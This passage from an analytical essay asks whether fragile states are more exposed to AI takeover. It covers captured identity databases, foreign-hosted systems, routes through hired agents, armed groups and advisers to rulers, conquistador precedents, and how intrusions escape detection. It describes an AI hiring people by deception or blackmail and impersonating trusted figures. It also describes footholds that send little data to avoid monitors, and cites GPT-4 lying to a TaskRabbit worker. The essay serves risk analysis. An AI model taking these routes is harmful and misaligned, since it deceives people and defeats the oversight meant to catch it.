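The blackout is only a partial guide to what an AI could do. The RSF had soldiers in the building, while an AI would have to get into the equipment remotely or find people to enter for it. The RSF also only turned the networks off, and an AI that did the same would lose most of its own access to the country. But the concentration of control would matter in an AI takeover too, because whoever held a few buildings in one city could decide whether tens of millions of people could make a call or buy bread.

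### Records that changed hands

During the war in Afghanistan, the United States and its allies built some of the world's most ambitious identity systems there, when most Afghans had never been online. Soldiers carried handheld scanners that recorded fingerprints, irises and faces, partly to find bomb makers and partly to check the people who worked on their bases. Another system, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, was meant to stop commanders from drawing wages for nonexistent soldiers. MIT Technology Review reported that it held about half a million records, covering nearly every member of the army and police. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of the tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit.

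When the government fell in August 2021, the Taliban took over the ministries and much of what was in them. The Intercept reported that they had seized some of the scanners, and according to MIT Technology Review, the pay system's designers had made no plan to delete the data if the Taliban took power. It is less clear how much of this the Taliban could use. The main American biometric database was on servers in the United States, and reading the scanners may have required equipment or skills that the Taliban lacked. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that Taliban forces had taken fingerprints and iris scans from people they detained. It believed the Taliban were checking these against the captured systems, but outsiders could not establish how often this led to arrests or killings. German researchers who bought several of the scanners on eBay showed that some were easy to read. One device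 held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people.

The databases made it easier for the Taliban to find particular people and their families. They did not give the Taliban control of Afghanistan, because the Taliban had already won the war when they got them. If such records were on a machine an AI could reach, it could use them in the same way without capturing any offices. The Afghan case also shows how quickly a system can change hands in a fragile state. The designers of the pay system assumed that the Afghan government would go on guarding it, but that government disappeared within days.

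Somalia introduced an electronic visa system in September 2025 and required foreign visitors to apply online. In November, the American embassy in Mogadishu warned of credible allegations that hackers had broken in and exposed the data of at least 35,000 people, possibly including thousands of Americans. The leaked details included names, photographs, birth dates and home addresses. The government moved the service to a new web address, but Al Jazeera reported in December that the replacement site also had a flaw, which would let outsiders download other people's visas.

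An AI in control of this system could identify every foreign diplomat, aid worker and investor who was about to arrive, and it might be able to approve or refuse their applications. That would be useful to a kidnapper or a spy, but it would give an AI very little power over Somalis, because most of them never apply for a Somali visa. Somalia has few government systems, and this one lost its data within three months of being introduced. The breach is better evidence of how easily someone can get into a new government system than of what they can do from there.

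### Systems kept abroad

Much of the digital infrastructure that fragile states depend on is in other countries. Mahler and colleagues report that low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data center capacity but can still use AI by renting computing power elsewhere. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* recommends that the countries least ready for AI "rely mostly on cloud computing and foreign data centers." This is sensible advice for a government that can't power its own server room reliably, but following it means the government can't physically shut down the machines or examine them for signs of an intruder.

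Aid agencies keep some of the most important records. The World Food Programme's registration system, SCOPE, holds details of tens of millions of people who receive food or cash, many of them in countries whose governments have no comparable list. Where the agency feeds much of the population, someone who could edit that list could decide who eats. In June 2019, the agency suspended some of its aid in Houthi-controlled Yemen, affecting about 850,000 people in the capital, after a dispute over control of such data. The agency was worried that officials were diverting food and wanted to register recipients by fingerprint, but the Houthis objected to a foreign organization holding the data.

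Keeping records in a rich country does not make them safe. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered that intruders had entered servers in Switzerland about 70 days earlier and reached the data of more than 515,000 people, including detainees and families separated by war. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the records, and none of their governments could have detected the intrusion.

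Satellite internet takes the connection out of a government's control. During Sudan's blackout, people in areas without service paid by the hour to use Starlink terminals, which connect through SpaceX's satellites without any local phone company. RSF fighters controlled or taxed many of them. When SpaceX warned in the spring of 2024 that it would cut off terminals in countries where it had no license, including Sudan, dozens of humanitarian and rights organizations asked it not to. Their staff and the people they served had come to depend on a service that one foreign company could cut off. In July 2025, a fault in Starlink's software took most of the network down worldwide for about two and a half hours.

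Foreign hosting may well be the most secure option available to a fragile state. A large cloud company employs more security engineers than all of South Sudan's ministries combined, and it can watch for attacks it has already seen elsewhere. But it is unlikely to give a small customer in Juba high priority. An AI that got into the company's systems would also reach every country that used them, and people in those countries might have no way to tell.

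### Number, power and guards

The few-levers claim is about the number of levers, but how well a country is protected also depends on how much each lever controls and who guards it.

A hypothetical example shows why the power of each lever matters. In one country, 20 companies each handle 5 percent of payments. In another, one company handles 75 percent, and people make the rest in cash. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of capturing any given company, and each attempt is independent. To control more than half of all payments in the first country, it would have to capture at least 11 companies, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. In the second country, it would need to capture only one, and the chance is 5 percent. The second country is therefore more vulnerable to an attacker that wants power over the whole economy, even though the attacker would capture a smaller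 share of payments there on average (0.05 × 75 = 3.75 percent, compared with 5 percent in the first).

Real attempts are not independent, since the 20 companies may share software. Highly digitized countries also have single points of failure, such as interbank payment networks, and if an attacker can capture one of these, the first country loses most of its advantage. A country's vulnerability depends on whether its most powerful systems are well guarded and whether people could manage without them, and neither can be inferred from the number of people online.

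How well systems are guarded is harder to assess than their number or power. A system's owner may have good engineers, as Hormuud seems to, while no regulator is able to check their work. Or the people capable of guarding the system may be in another country and answer to somebody else. As governments adopt AI, they will need people who can tell when it goes wrong. The World Bank found that ability limited in low- and lower-middle-income countries, where more than half of the agencies it surveyed had no means of evaluating performance.

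Of the six countries, South Sudan comes closest to fitting the few-levers claim. It has the lowest internet use, people pay mostly in cash, and no phone company there has anything like Hormuud's hold on the economy. Even so, the government gets most of its revenue from oil, which it can export only through pipelines that cross Sudan. When the larger pipeline ruptured in a war zone in February 2024, exports through it stopped for about a year, and soldiers and civil servants went unpaid for months. No hacker was involved, but the lever that mattered most to the government was in another country, where nobody in Juba could guard or repair it.

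## Could an AI gain control through people, money and weapons instead of networks?

An AI that found nothing worth hacking in South Sudan could still hire people there. Before computers existed, foreign powers ruled distant countries by paying local agents, arming one side in a conflict, advising kings and landing soldiers. An AI could try a version of each method without a digitized society, though most would require some people to have phones.

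*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, describes how AI systems could gain control through people and money. Karnofsky assumes the systems can do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer and may come to rival humans in number. They could win human allies by deception, by blackmail or by sincerely promising to treat them well later. These allies could then rent servers and buy land for an "AI headquarters," which the authorities would struggle to spot because it would officially belong to people. An AI might also make a deal with a government to defend a piece of territory. Karnofsky is writing about the defeat of all humanity, and he acknowledges that the details are speculative.

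### Paying and deceiving people

To work through hired people, an AI needs money, a way to deliver it and a way to check that they have done the job. Money may be the easiest of these to get. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. At a hypothetical wage of $200 a month, that sum would pay 10,000 fighters for about 62 years. Delivery is harder, because someone has to turn the cryptocurrency into money that local people accept and, where there is no mobile money, carry it to them.

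People can be hired without knowing who is paying them. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the errand platform TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. In 2024, a young British man took instructions from Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram and found others to set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. British detectives caught the group, but a similar arrangement would probably last longer in a country with few working detectives.

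An AI could also pose as someone people already trust. Many people in fragile states depend on a charity, company or relative abroad that they rarely see in person, so an unseen employer would not seem strange. The BBC reported in 2023 that an anonymous TikTok account had drawn hundreds of thousands of views with recordings imitating Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's deposed president. A forged order to one commander might do more harm, although a commander with relatives at headquarters can call them to check.

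The main weakness of hired help is unreliability. Someone who takes the money and does nothing faces no punishment unless the AI pays somebody else to inflict it, and that person may also do nothing. Paying in installments, after receiving photographs or other proof, would reduce the losses. Hired help suits errands better than government, which needs people to obey orders they dislike and keep obeying when someone else offers more.

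### Backing an armed group

Many fragile states have several armed groups looking for a sponsor. An AI could offer one of them money, intercepted enemy messages, satellite image analysis or better drone software. The AI would need a leader willing to deal with it, or a person to pose as the sponsor, and it would have to offer something the group couldn't get more easily elsewhere. That could be difficult where foreign governments are already competing for influence, as in Sudan, because they can deliver artillery and ammunition.

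Sponsors of armed groups often back the losing side. In 2006, the United States supported an alliance of warlords in Mogadishu, but the Council of Islamic Courts, an Islamist movement, defeated it in June. A sponsor can also lose its influence when its side wins, because a group that has captured a port can live on customs duties. An AI would keep its influence only if the group still needed something from it, such as drone software that the AI could switch off.

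### Sending its own machines

An AI could bring in satellite terminals, solar panels, drones and perhaps robots instead of relying on the country's computers. Someone would have to buy the equipment, get it across a border, assemble it and keep it supplied with power and spare parts. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only aerial and ground drones, but soldiers prepared the drones and steered them remotely. An AI might do the steering, but it would still need people for most of the repairs.

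The equipment would also be vulnerable. A satellite company can cut off its terminals, thieves can strip solar panels, and a foreign air force can bomb anything that looks like a base. Machines could probably hold a fenced site, such as an airstrip or one of Karnofsky's headquarters, long before they could police a country. Drones can threaten a village but are poor at identifying which residents are hiding weapons.

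### Advising a ruler

An AI might gain control more easily by influencing one person whom others already obey. A president might first use an AI to draft letters, then to summarize intelligence reports, and later to choose which officers to promote. A government at war might take these steps faster. If the advice worked, the president would rely on it more, and the officials who could have checked it might leave or get out of the habit of checking. Eventually the president might sign whatever the AI prepared because no official knew how to run the government without it.

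The East India Company, a British trading firm, gained control of Bengal in a comparable way. In 1757, its officer Robert Clive conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the Bengali army, who held back his troops at the Battle of Plassey. The company made Mir Jafar ruler, and he depended on its soldiers to stay in power. It replaced him three years later, when he couldn't pay what it demanded, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

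The company had an army, however, and a ruler can stop using an AI adviser that doesn't have one. Presidents who have survived several coup attempts tend to trust nobody for long. Their ministers may use rival AI products that give conflicting advice. An AI that controls a president would also have little power outside the capital if the president has little there.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

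The best-known historical argument that an AI could take power through people, money and weapons is in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an AI Impacts essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting project AI 2027. Kokotajlo wrote that three conquests in the early 1500s suggest an AI could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined, which some people had thought necessary.

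| Conqueror | Target | Usual or initial force | Local conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | Aztec Empire | About 500 men | Subject peoples resented Aztec rule; smallpox arrived partway through |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | Inca Empire | 168 soldiers | A civil war and an epidemic |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | About 1,000 men | Local rivalries, but no epidemic |

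Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for months. An uprising drove the Spaniards out, but Cortés came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor a peaceful meeting and ambushed him there. He gave orders through the captive emperor, then killed him and installed puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

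Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of Cortés's conquest of Mexico. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they would probably have failed, even though they knew the country far better. The Europeans also had more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples, and judged well when they could break a promise and whom they could turn against whom. An AI with a similar edge in technology and cunning might gain control without any miraculous weapon. In a scenario AI Impacts published, people with AI advisers defeat people without them. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers and use the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

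In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from the same year, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." People tend to side with whomever they expect others to side with. A small early victory therefore brings the conqueror allies, who make the next victory easier, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once.

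None of this was about fragile states, but they have much of what the conquistadors exploited. Their people are often divided, and some would welcome outside help against a neighbor or a government they hate.

### Disease, allies and bodies

Matthew Barnett, responding to the essay, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquest. By some estimates, smallpox killed between 60 and 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. Before Pizarro arrived, it had already killed an emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off the civil war. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics.

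Kokotajlo replied that even a 90 percent loss would not explain the result. A society 10,000 times the size of the invading force would still be 1,000 times its size after the loss, and conquering it would still be remarkable. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its power, because its chain of command collapses too. They also disagreed about the third case, Afonso's victories. Disease played no part in them, but Barnett pointed out that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, not whole civilizations.

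The timing supports Kokotajlo in Mexico and Barnett in Peru. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found his most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, before smallpox reached the Aztec capital. Pizarro arrived after the epidemic had already torn Peru apart. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the argument might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption," then withdrew the concession after reading three books on the subject. The concession would matter little for fragile states, where chaos and disruption are common.

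Local allies complicate the argument more. By Kokotajlo's own count, they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, so one could equally describe the fall of Tenochtitlán as a war among the peoples of Mexico in which some Spaniards took part. The Tlaxcalans wanted to beat an old enemy and kept special privileges afterward. Kokotajlo accepts that allies are important and builds the theory of takeover around them. But relying on allies makes the outcome depend heavily on what local people want, and an AI's allies might plan to get rid of it as soon as they had won.

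The conquistadors were also physically present, and Cortés could seize an emperor because he was in the palace with armed men. An AI working by phone would have to hire kidnappers, and they, rather than the AI, would control the hostage. Unless the AI had also hired enforcers, people could get rid of it by hanging up, without the fighting it took to get rid of the Spaniards.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had few failures, apart from perhaps a dozen expeditions that found little and starved. But the Spaniards also fought the Mapuche of southern Chile for generations and never subdued them.

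### Is a country without a center harder to rule?

Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro, reached Chile in 1541 and founded Santiago. When he pushed south, the Mapuche resisted and killed him in 1553. Each Mapuche community had its own chief, so the Spanish had no emperor to capture. In wartime the chiefs met to choose a common commander, whom they could replace if he died. In 1598, at Curalaba, about 600 Mapuche warriors ambushed the Spanish governor and killed all but two of the 50 or so Spaniards with him. The uprising that followed destroyed seven Spanish towns. Most Mapuche south of the Bío Bío River stayed independent until the Republic of Chile conquered them between 1861 and 1883.

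The textbook account *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* also describes the well-organized empires as more vulnerable to wholesale takeover than decentralized peoples. An invader who captured an empire's rulers also gained its tax collectors and messengers. In decentralized Chile, the Spaniards would have had to conquer one valley after another.

Besides being decentralized, the Mapuche lived in remote Chile, and Peru offered the Spaniards more silver for less fighting. The Taíno of Hispaniola were also decentralized, with several chiefs and no emperor, yet the Spaniards and their diseases destroyed their society within a few decades. Epidemics reached the Mapuche too, which makes it harder to explain the fall of the empires by disease alone.

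Machiavelli described the general pattern before Cortés sailed, in chapter 4 of *The Prince*, written about 1513. The Ottoman sultan governed through servants whom he appointed and moved as he liked. An attacker couldn't expect them to defect and bring followers, so he would have to beat a united army. Once he had beaten it and killed the ruling family, he would have nobody left to fear. The king of France governed among barons who had their own lands and loyal subjects. An attacker could always find a discontented baron to let him in, but afterward he would have endless trouble from both the barons who had helped him and those he had crushed, because he could neither satisfy nor exterminate them all.

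The Aztec Empire was vulnerable to Cortés because it had an emperor he could seize and resentful subjects who would let him in. Somalia in the 1990s had rival factions but no central ruler to seize. An AI could easily have found a faction to work with there, but winning it over would have given the AI little authority over the others.

If Machiavelli was right, the formula e × (1 − d × r) leaves out a step, because it treats every foothold that survives as lasting control. One can add g, the chance that a surviving foothold grows into control of the country:

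chance of lasting control = e × (1 − d × r) × g

Without this step, the risks were 0.112 for the invented digitized state and 0.137 for the invented fragile one. If g is 0.8 in the digitized state, where most people depend on the same few systems, and 0.5 in the fragile one, the risks fall to 0.090 and 0.068, which makes the fragile state safer. The fragile state is safer whenever its g is less than about 82 percent of the digitized state's. Nobody has measured g for an AI, but there is some historical reason to think it differs between countries.

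Some of the difficulties that defeated human conquerors would be easier for an AI to handle. It could talk to thousands of chiefs at once, each in their own language, whereas a king could not listen to every baron. It could also wait for old loyalties to fade. Machiavelli observed that the Romans held Gaul, Spain and Greece securely only after people there had forgotten their old principalities. But an AI could not satisfy two clans that claim the same well, however much attention it gave them.

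The political scientist James C. Scott argues in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that some peoples have deliberately made themselves hard to rule. He studied the highlands that run from Vietnam to northeastern India, home to about 100 million people from minority groups. Over some 2,000 years, Scott claims, their ancestors fled taxes, forced labor and conscription in the valleys. They lived scattered in rough country, moved often, grew crops that suited this way of life, and kept their ethnic identities flexible. Officials couldn't tax or draft people they couldn't find or count, and even the hill peoples' lack of writing may have helped.

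An AI would face a similar problem in a country with no census, few addresses and land rights that exist mainly in the memories of elders. It could learn a lot from satellite images and phone calls, but it would have no full register of residents or landowners to consult.

Scott warns that the argument largely stops applying after 1945, because railroads, all-weather roads, telephones, helicopters and information technology let states reach places that distance had once protected. The Chilean army that finally defeated the Mapuche had railroads and the telegraph. AI would be another of these technologies. But reaching people is easier than governing them. For 20 years, American forces could watch or bomb almost any valley in Afghanistan, but the Taliban still governed much of the countryside.

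### Al-Qaeda in Somalia

Al-Qaeda tried to exploit the collapse of the Somali state in the 1990s and mostly failed. *Al-Qa’ida’s (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* (2007), a report from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, reconstructs what happened from 27 captured documents. In February 1993, al-Qaeda began sending small teams of experienced men to Somalia through Kenya. Its leaders expected cheap weapons, poor young recruits and no police. Over about 18 months, the teams set up three training camps in Somalia and the neighboring Ogaden region of Ethiopia, but won few lasting allies.

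| Obstacle | What al-Qaeda met | Would it hinder an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion and theft | Eight Arabs needed 80 local guards for one journey; an ally took $20,000 for a council that didn't even have maps of enemy positions | Yes, whenever it paid people or sent goods |
| Clan loyalties | Recruits put their clans first, and allies cared more about local rivals than about fighting Americans | Yes, and probably more than anything else |
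| Suspicion of outsiders | Nomads quickly spread news of strangers, and Sufi clerics resisted al-Qaeda's stricter form of Islam | Less, if it hid behind local people |
| Cost of supply | A trip from Nairobi to one camp cost $150 a person; running a camp for three months cost at least $130,000 | Little for advice and messages, a lot for machines |
| Foreign strikes | Ethiopia crushed al-Qaeda's Somali allies in 1996 and 1997, and American aircraft attacked suspected members in 2007 | Yes for helpers and equipment inside the country, no for computers elsewhere |

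An AI would avoid many of the daily hardships described in these documents, such as bad water, biting insects and broken vehicles. Winning people's loyalty would be harder. People who joined al-Qaeda risked losing their clan's protection for the sake of foreigners who might soon leave, and an AI would have to ask people to take a similar risk. It would also have competitors, as al-Qaeda did. When a businessman began giving money to local sheikhs, one al-Qaeda commander decided that businessmen were now the main enemy.

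Al-Qaeda did better in Somalia where it asked less of people or offered them more. It hired a boat captain whom one of its own men described as untrustworthy but excellent at his job, and the Combating Terrorism Center worried that almost any Somali businessman would carry people or cargo for a fee without asking questions. At Ras Kamboni, a fishing settlement near the Kenyan border, al-Qaeda's men kept bandits away and guarded the well, and they reported that the residents asked them to stay and govern. An AI that could pay for honest guards, settle disputes or give reliable medical advice by phone might receive a similar welcome where the state offers none of these services.

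Kenya suited al-Qaeda much better than Somalia did. It had working airports, banks and phones, and its police rarely interfered. It also had a recognized government, so foreign forces couldn't simply attack targets there as they could in Somalia. The West Point researchers concluded that weak states are more useful to terrorists than failed ones. Fragile states that still partly function may likewise be more useful than collapsed ones to an AI that needs a safe place to run its servers, since it would need steady electricity, fast connections and enforced property rights.

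It is unclear how far this evidence applies. The documents are only a fraction of what al-Qaeda's men wrote. Some of the men exaggerated their achievements, and several knew little about Somalia. They also worked there before mobile phones, and complained that they were short of communications equipment and had difficulty moving money. Neither problem would hinder an AI much in a country where most people now send money by phone.

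Later events in Somalia suggest that state collapse hinders outsiders more than local groups. The Council of Islamic Courts won support by restoring order and appealing to Somalis across clan lines, and took most of southern and central Somalia in the second half of 2006. It fell apart within weeks of an Ethiopian invasion, but its militant youth wing, al-Shabaab, lasted much longer. Barkley's *The Last Vestiges of Statehood* examines how the home-grown group used the conditions left by the collapse to build power in Somalia and attack Kenya and Uganda. An AI would be even more of an outsider than al-Qaeda was, so its best chance would be to work through a group with local roots, like al-Shabaab, though it would then depend on leaders who have spent years learning to detect infiltrators.

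### Coups with AI help

Human plotters could also use many of these routes. Some people expect AI-enabled coups to happen first in developing countries, partly because these countries depend on models made by foreign companies. Those companies' safeguards follow the laws and politics of their home countries, so a model that would refuse to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one abroad. A company or foreign government competing for minerals or military advantage could have a reason to back a small local group. Methods that worked in a poor country could later spread to rich ones.

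Parts of this have precedents. The United Fruit Company, an American firm that owned huge estates in Guatemala, lobbied Washington to act against the country's elected government, which fell in a CIA-organized coup in 1954. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. The claim about safeguards has less evidence. In its dispute with the US Department of War, Anthropic opposed mass surveillance of Americans but did not insist on the same protection for people elsewhere. That position concerns surveillance and doesn't show that any model would help plan a coup.

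The prediction could also come true simply because most coups happen in poorer countries. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023 without any known help from AI. The first coup in which AI plays a large part may also happen in a poorer country, even if AI doesn't make coups more likely.

AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. A general who commands armed drones needs fewer willing soldiers than one who commands infantry. This favors plotters in countries with highly automated armed forces, which most fragile states lack. In those states, AI would probably help more with planning, propaganda and tracking opponents, and the plotters would still have to win over the officers who control the capital's barracks.

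The difference between an AI-assisted coup and an AI takeover is who would keep power if the new ruler and the AI came into conflict. A colonel who could switch the system off and keep the army is a dictator using the AI as a tool. If the officers and paymasters would keep following the AI's instructions without the colonel, the AI is in charge. Some rulers would fall in between because they could switch it off only by losing the payroll or the air defenses.

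A human coup can lead to AI control because it removes the judges, journalists and rival officers who might have objected to the AI's growing role, and leaves the AI with only one person to persuade. The shift from human to AI control would be hardest to complete in an army that still depends on personal loyalty. Soldiers there follow a colonel they know, often from their own region or clan, and would have little reason to obey the colonel's software after the colonel was gone.

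## Would anyone notice an AI that had gained a foothold?

An AI that has broken into a ministry's server or hired a few militiamen can widen its control only if nobody finds it first. For anyone to find it on a server, the server must keep logs, and someone must read them and notice that something is wrong. That person needs somewhere to report it, usually a computer emergency response team (CERT), and the officials who receive the report must believe it.

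Detection fails if any of these steps fails. If each step independently had an 80 percent chance of working, people would catch about 41 percent of intrusions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50 percent each, they would catch about 6 percent, so a country could miss nearly all intrusions without being very bad at any one step.

### How long intruders last

Most intruders leave traces in logs, which record who connected to a machine and what they did there. Organizations that can afford it also install sensors, which are programs that monitor each computer for odd behavior and alert the security staff.

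Even these organizations can take months to notice an intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that the Google subsidiary investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days when someone noticed, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days both for spies and for North Koreans who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These remote workers may be the closest match for an AI that poses as a contractor, because they log in with passwords their employer gave them. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network, stayed for 393 days on average.

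BRICKSTORM lasts so long partly because its users install it on network equipment, which has little storage and can't run the usual security programs, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Many organizations also delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover a year-old intrusion, they can no longer tell how it began or what the intruder took.

In 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, the organization found the first evidence of the intrusion itself. It learned from an outside party in 34 percent, and from the attackers in the other 14 percent, as when a ransomware gang demands payment. An AI trying to keep its foothold would not announce itself, so a ministry with no security staff would have to rely on a warning from outside.

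These figures probably make detection look faster than it is. They cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, and only organizations that brought in Mandiant, which few poor governments do. Mandiant gives no separate figure for poor countries, and nobody else seems to have a good one, partly because many incidents there go unreported. A ministry gains little by announcing that it has lost its data, and the law may not require it to. According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), some countries' rules on reporting breaches are ambiguous, and not all set a deadline or make clear which authority should respond.

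### Where response teams are missing

The ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index is the best available guide to which countries have the basic means to detect an AI that had gained a foothold. It gives each of 194 countries a score out of 100 for its cybersecurity laws, technical capacity, organization, training and cooperation, and sorts the countries into five tiers.

| Tier | Score | Some of the countries in it |
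|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95–100 | United States, Estonia, Kenya, Rwanda, Bangladesh |
| 2 | 85–95 | China, Canada, Zambia |
| 3 | 55–85 | Ukraine, New Zealand, Ethiopia, Libya, Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| 4 | 20–55 | Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Mali, Argentina |
| 5 | 0–20 | Afghanistan, Yemen, Central African Republic, North Korea |

The average score was 65.7. None of the six fragile states whose internet use was compared earlier ranked above Tier 4, and Afghanistan and Yemen were in Tier 5. Of the 194 countries, 139 had a national response team, including 89 percent of high-income countries but only 46 percent of low-income ones. In a country without one, a clerk who notices something strange may have nobody to call, and foreign experts who notice it may not know whom to warn.

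ITU cautions that the index records whether a measure exists, not how good it is. As a result, some of the groupings are odd. Argentina shares a tier with Somalia, and Ukraine, which runs a national monitoring system under constant Russian attack, shares one with Libya. North Korea is in the lowest tier, although Clarke and Knake gave it the best defense score of the five countries they scored. ITU can count only what governments document or make public, and North Korea makes very little public.

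Low scores therefore need some checking, and high scores need more, because a response team that exists on paper may have only a few unpaid engineers and no electricity. The data are also from 2023 and 2024, and ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) tentatively schedules the next edition for late 2027.

### The African Union's headquarters

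Officials may also disbelieve a warning, or say they do because it is convenient. China paid for the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. The Chinese company Huawei supplied most of the building's computer systems, according to New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). In January 2018, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that someone had been copying data from those systems to servers in Shanghai every night for about five years.

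According to Le Monde, the African Union's technicians discovered this in January 2017. Quartz's *China “gifted” the African Union a headquarters building* reports that they noticed data traffic peaking between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was empty. Asia Times adds that an Algerian team found a hidden way into the Chinese-supplied computers. The organization replaced its servers, and Ethiopian specialists searched the building and removed microphones from desks and walls. Officials kept the matter confidential, according to CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Le Monde made it public a year after the discovery.

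China's ambassador, Kuang Weilin, called the report "preposterous and absurd" and suggested that somebody wanted to damage China's relations with Africa. DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018) also quotes Ethiopia's prime minister, Hailemariam Desalegn, who said he didn't believe the report and that there was nothing to spy on. The head of the African Union's commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, rejected the report in Beijing alongside China's foreign minister and said the organization had no secret files (Africanews' *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on* (2018)).

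Outsiders cannot establish what happened, because Le Monde's sources were anonymous and the African Union has sided with China. A later intrusion is better documented. On January 17, 2020, Japan's response team told the African Union that it had seen unusual traffic between the organization and a Chinese hacking group nicknamed Bronze President, a Reuters reporter told VOA. The African Union's technicians traced the traffic to servers in the basement of an annex, which were sending out footage from security cameras across the site. Reuters' *Suspected Chinese hackers stole camera footage from African Union* (2020) made this public in December, after the news agency obtained an internal memo. China again denied involvement.

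If Le Monde was right, the thieves escaped notice for five years while copying data at the same time every night. An intruder who sent the same data during office hours, mixed in with the staff's own traffic, might have lasted longer. An AI could keep a foothold while sending almost no data. The African Union also had technicians and foreign partners to help it, which most ministries in Juba or Port-au-Prince can't count on.

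The politics of the case may apply to AI more closely than its technical details do. African leaders had good reasons not to quarrel with a government that was financing their roads and railways. A president whose payroll and air defenses run on one foreign company's AI would have similar reasons to dismiss a technician's report about that AI.

### Why war makes detection harder

Detecting a foothold also means recognizing what is behind it. Kempkey and colleagues give the fullest published account of why this would be difficult in a country at war. They ask whether wars other than those between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars, increase the danger from great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI. Such wars are common. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records begin in 1946.

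Kempkey and colleagues first consider how hasty deployment could lead to loss of control. A government that fears defeat may use an AI in military command, logistics or intelligence before making sure it is safe, because safety work takes time and may make the system slower or less capable. They also give reasons for doubt. Commanders may become more cautious in wartime, since a system that misbehaves can lose them a battle. Safety measures may barely reduce performance. And competition over AI may make people hurry whether or not there is a war.

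War may also lead people to give an AI wider powers, an argument that is strongest for fragile states in long conflicts. Fighting uses up money, staff and political attention, so leaders may hand AI the administrative and intelligence work that people used to do. Access to military data and messages would help a misaligned system understand its situation, authority to issue orders would let it act on its goals, and freedom from human approval would let its bad behavior continue unseen. But a government could require a person to approve important decisions, and AI might even strengthen a weak administration by keeping better records and reducing corruption. Kempkey and colleagues think the result depends mainly on whether AI helps officials check decisions or takes their place.

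Kempkey and colleagues' last pathway concerns finding and correcting a misaligned AI. Leaders who believe that the first side to get powerful AI will win may build their forces around it early. Its faults might appear only years later, when the army can no longer easily do without it. AI systems on different sides may also collude or escalate a fight in ways nobody planned, even if each one works properly on its own. Kempkey and colleagues expect this mostly in proxy wars and regional wars with many parties. They expect less trouble where armed forces keep their AI systems separate or adopt technology slowly. Many fragile states probably adopt it slowly.

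They then list three problems for anyone trying to stop such an AI. The observability problem is that monitors may have no reliable information from a war zone. The attribution problem is that they may see something is wrong but be unable to trace it to an AI. The intervention problem is that, even if they do trace it, nobody may have the undisputed authority, physical access and security needed to inspect the system or shut it down. In the formula e × (1 − d × r), observability and attribution together determine d, the chance of timely detection, while intervention corresponds to r, the chance of removal.

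Many of the AI systems that could gain a foothold would be ones the government had installed itself. A response team looking for a break-in would find none, because the logs would show an authorized program operating normally.

Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their study. They judge in words how likely the risks of war and terrorism are to increase, but they decline to put values on the risk of loss of control because these would suggest a precision they don't have. All three pathways require smaller powers or armed groups to obtain highly capable AI, perhaps through an arms race or models that anyone can download, and the researchers don't predict when that might happen. They offer little direct evidence that war has any of these effects on AI. The observability problem has the most support from other sources, since intruders already go unnoticed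 for months in peaceful countries with well-paid security staff.

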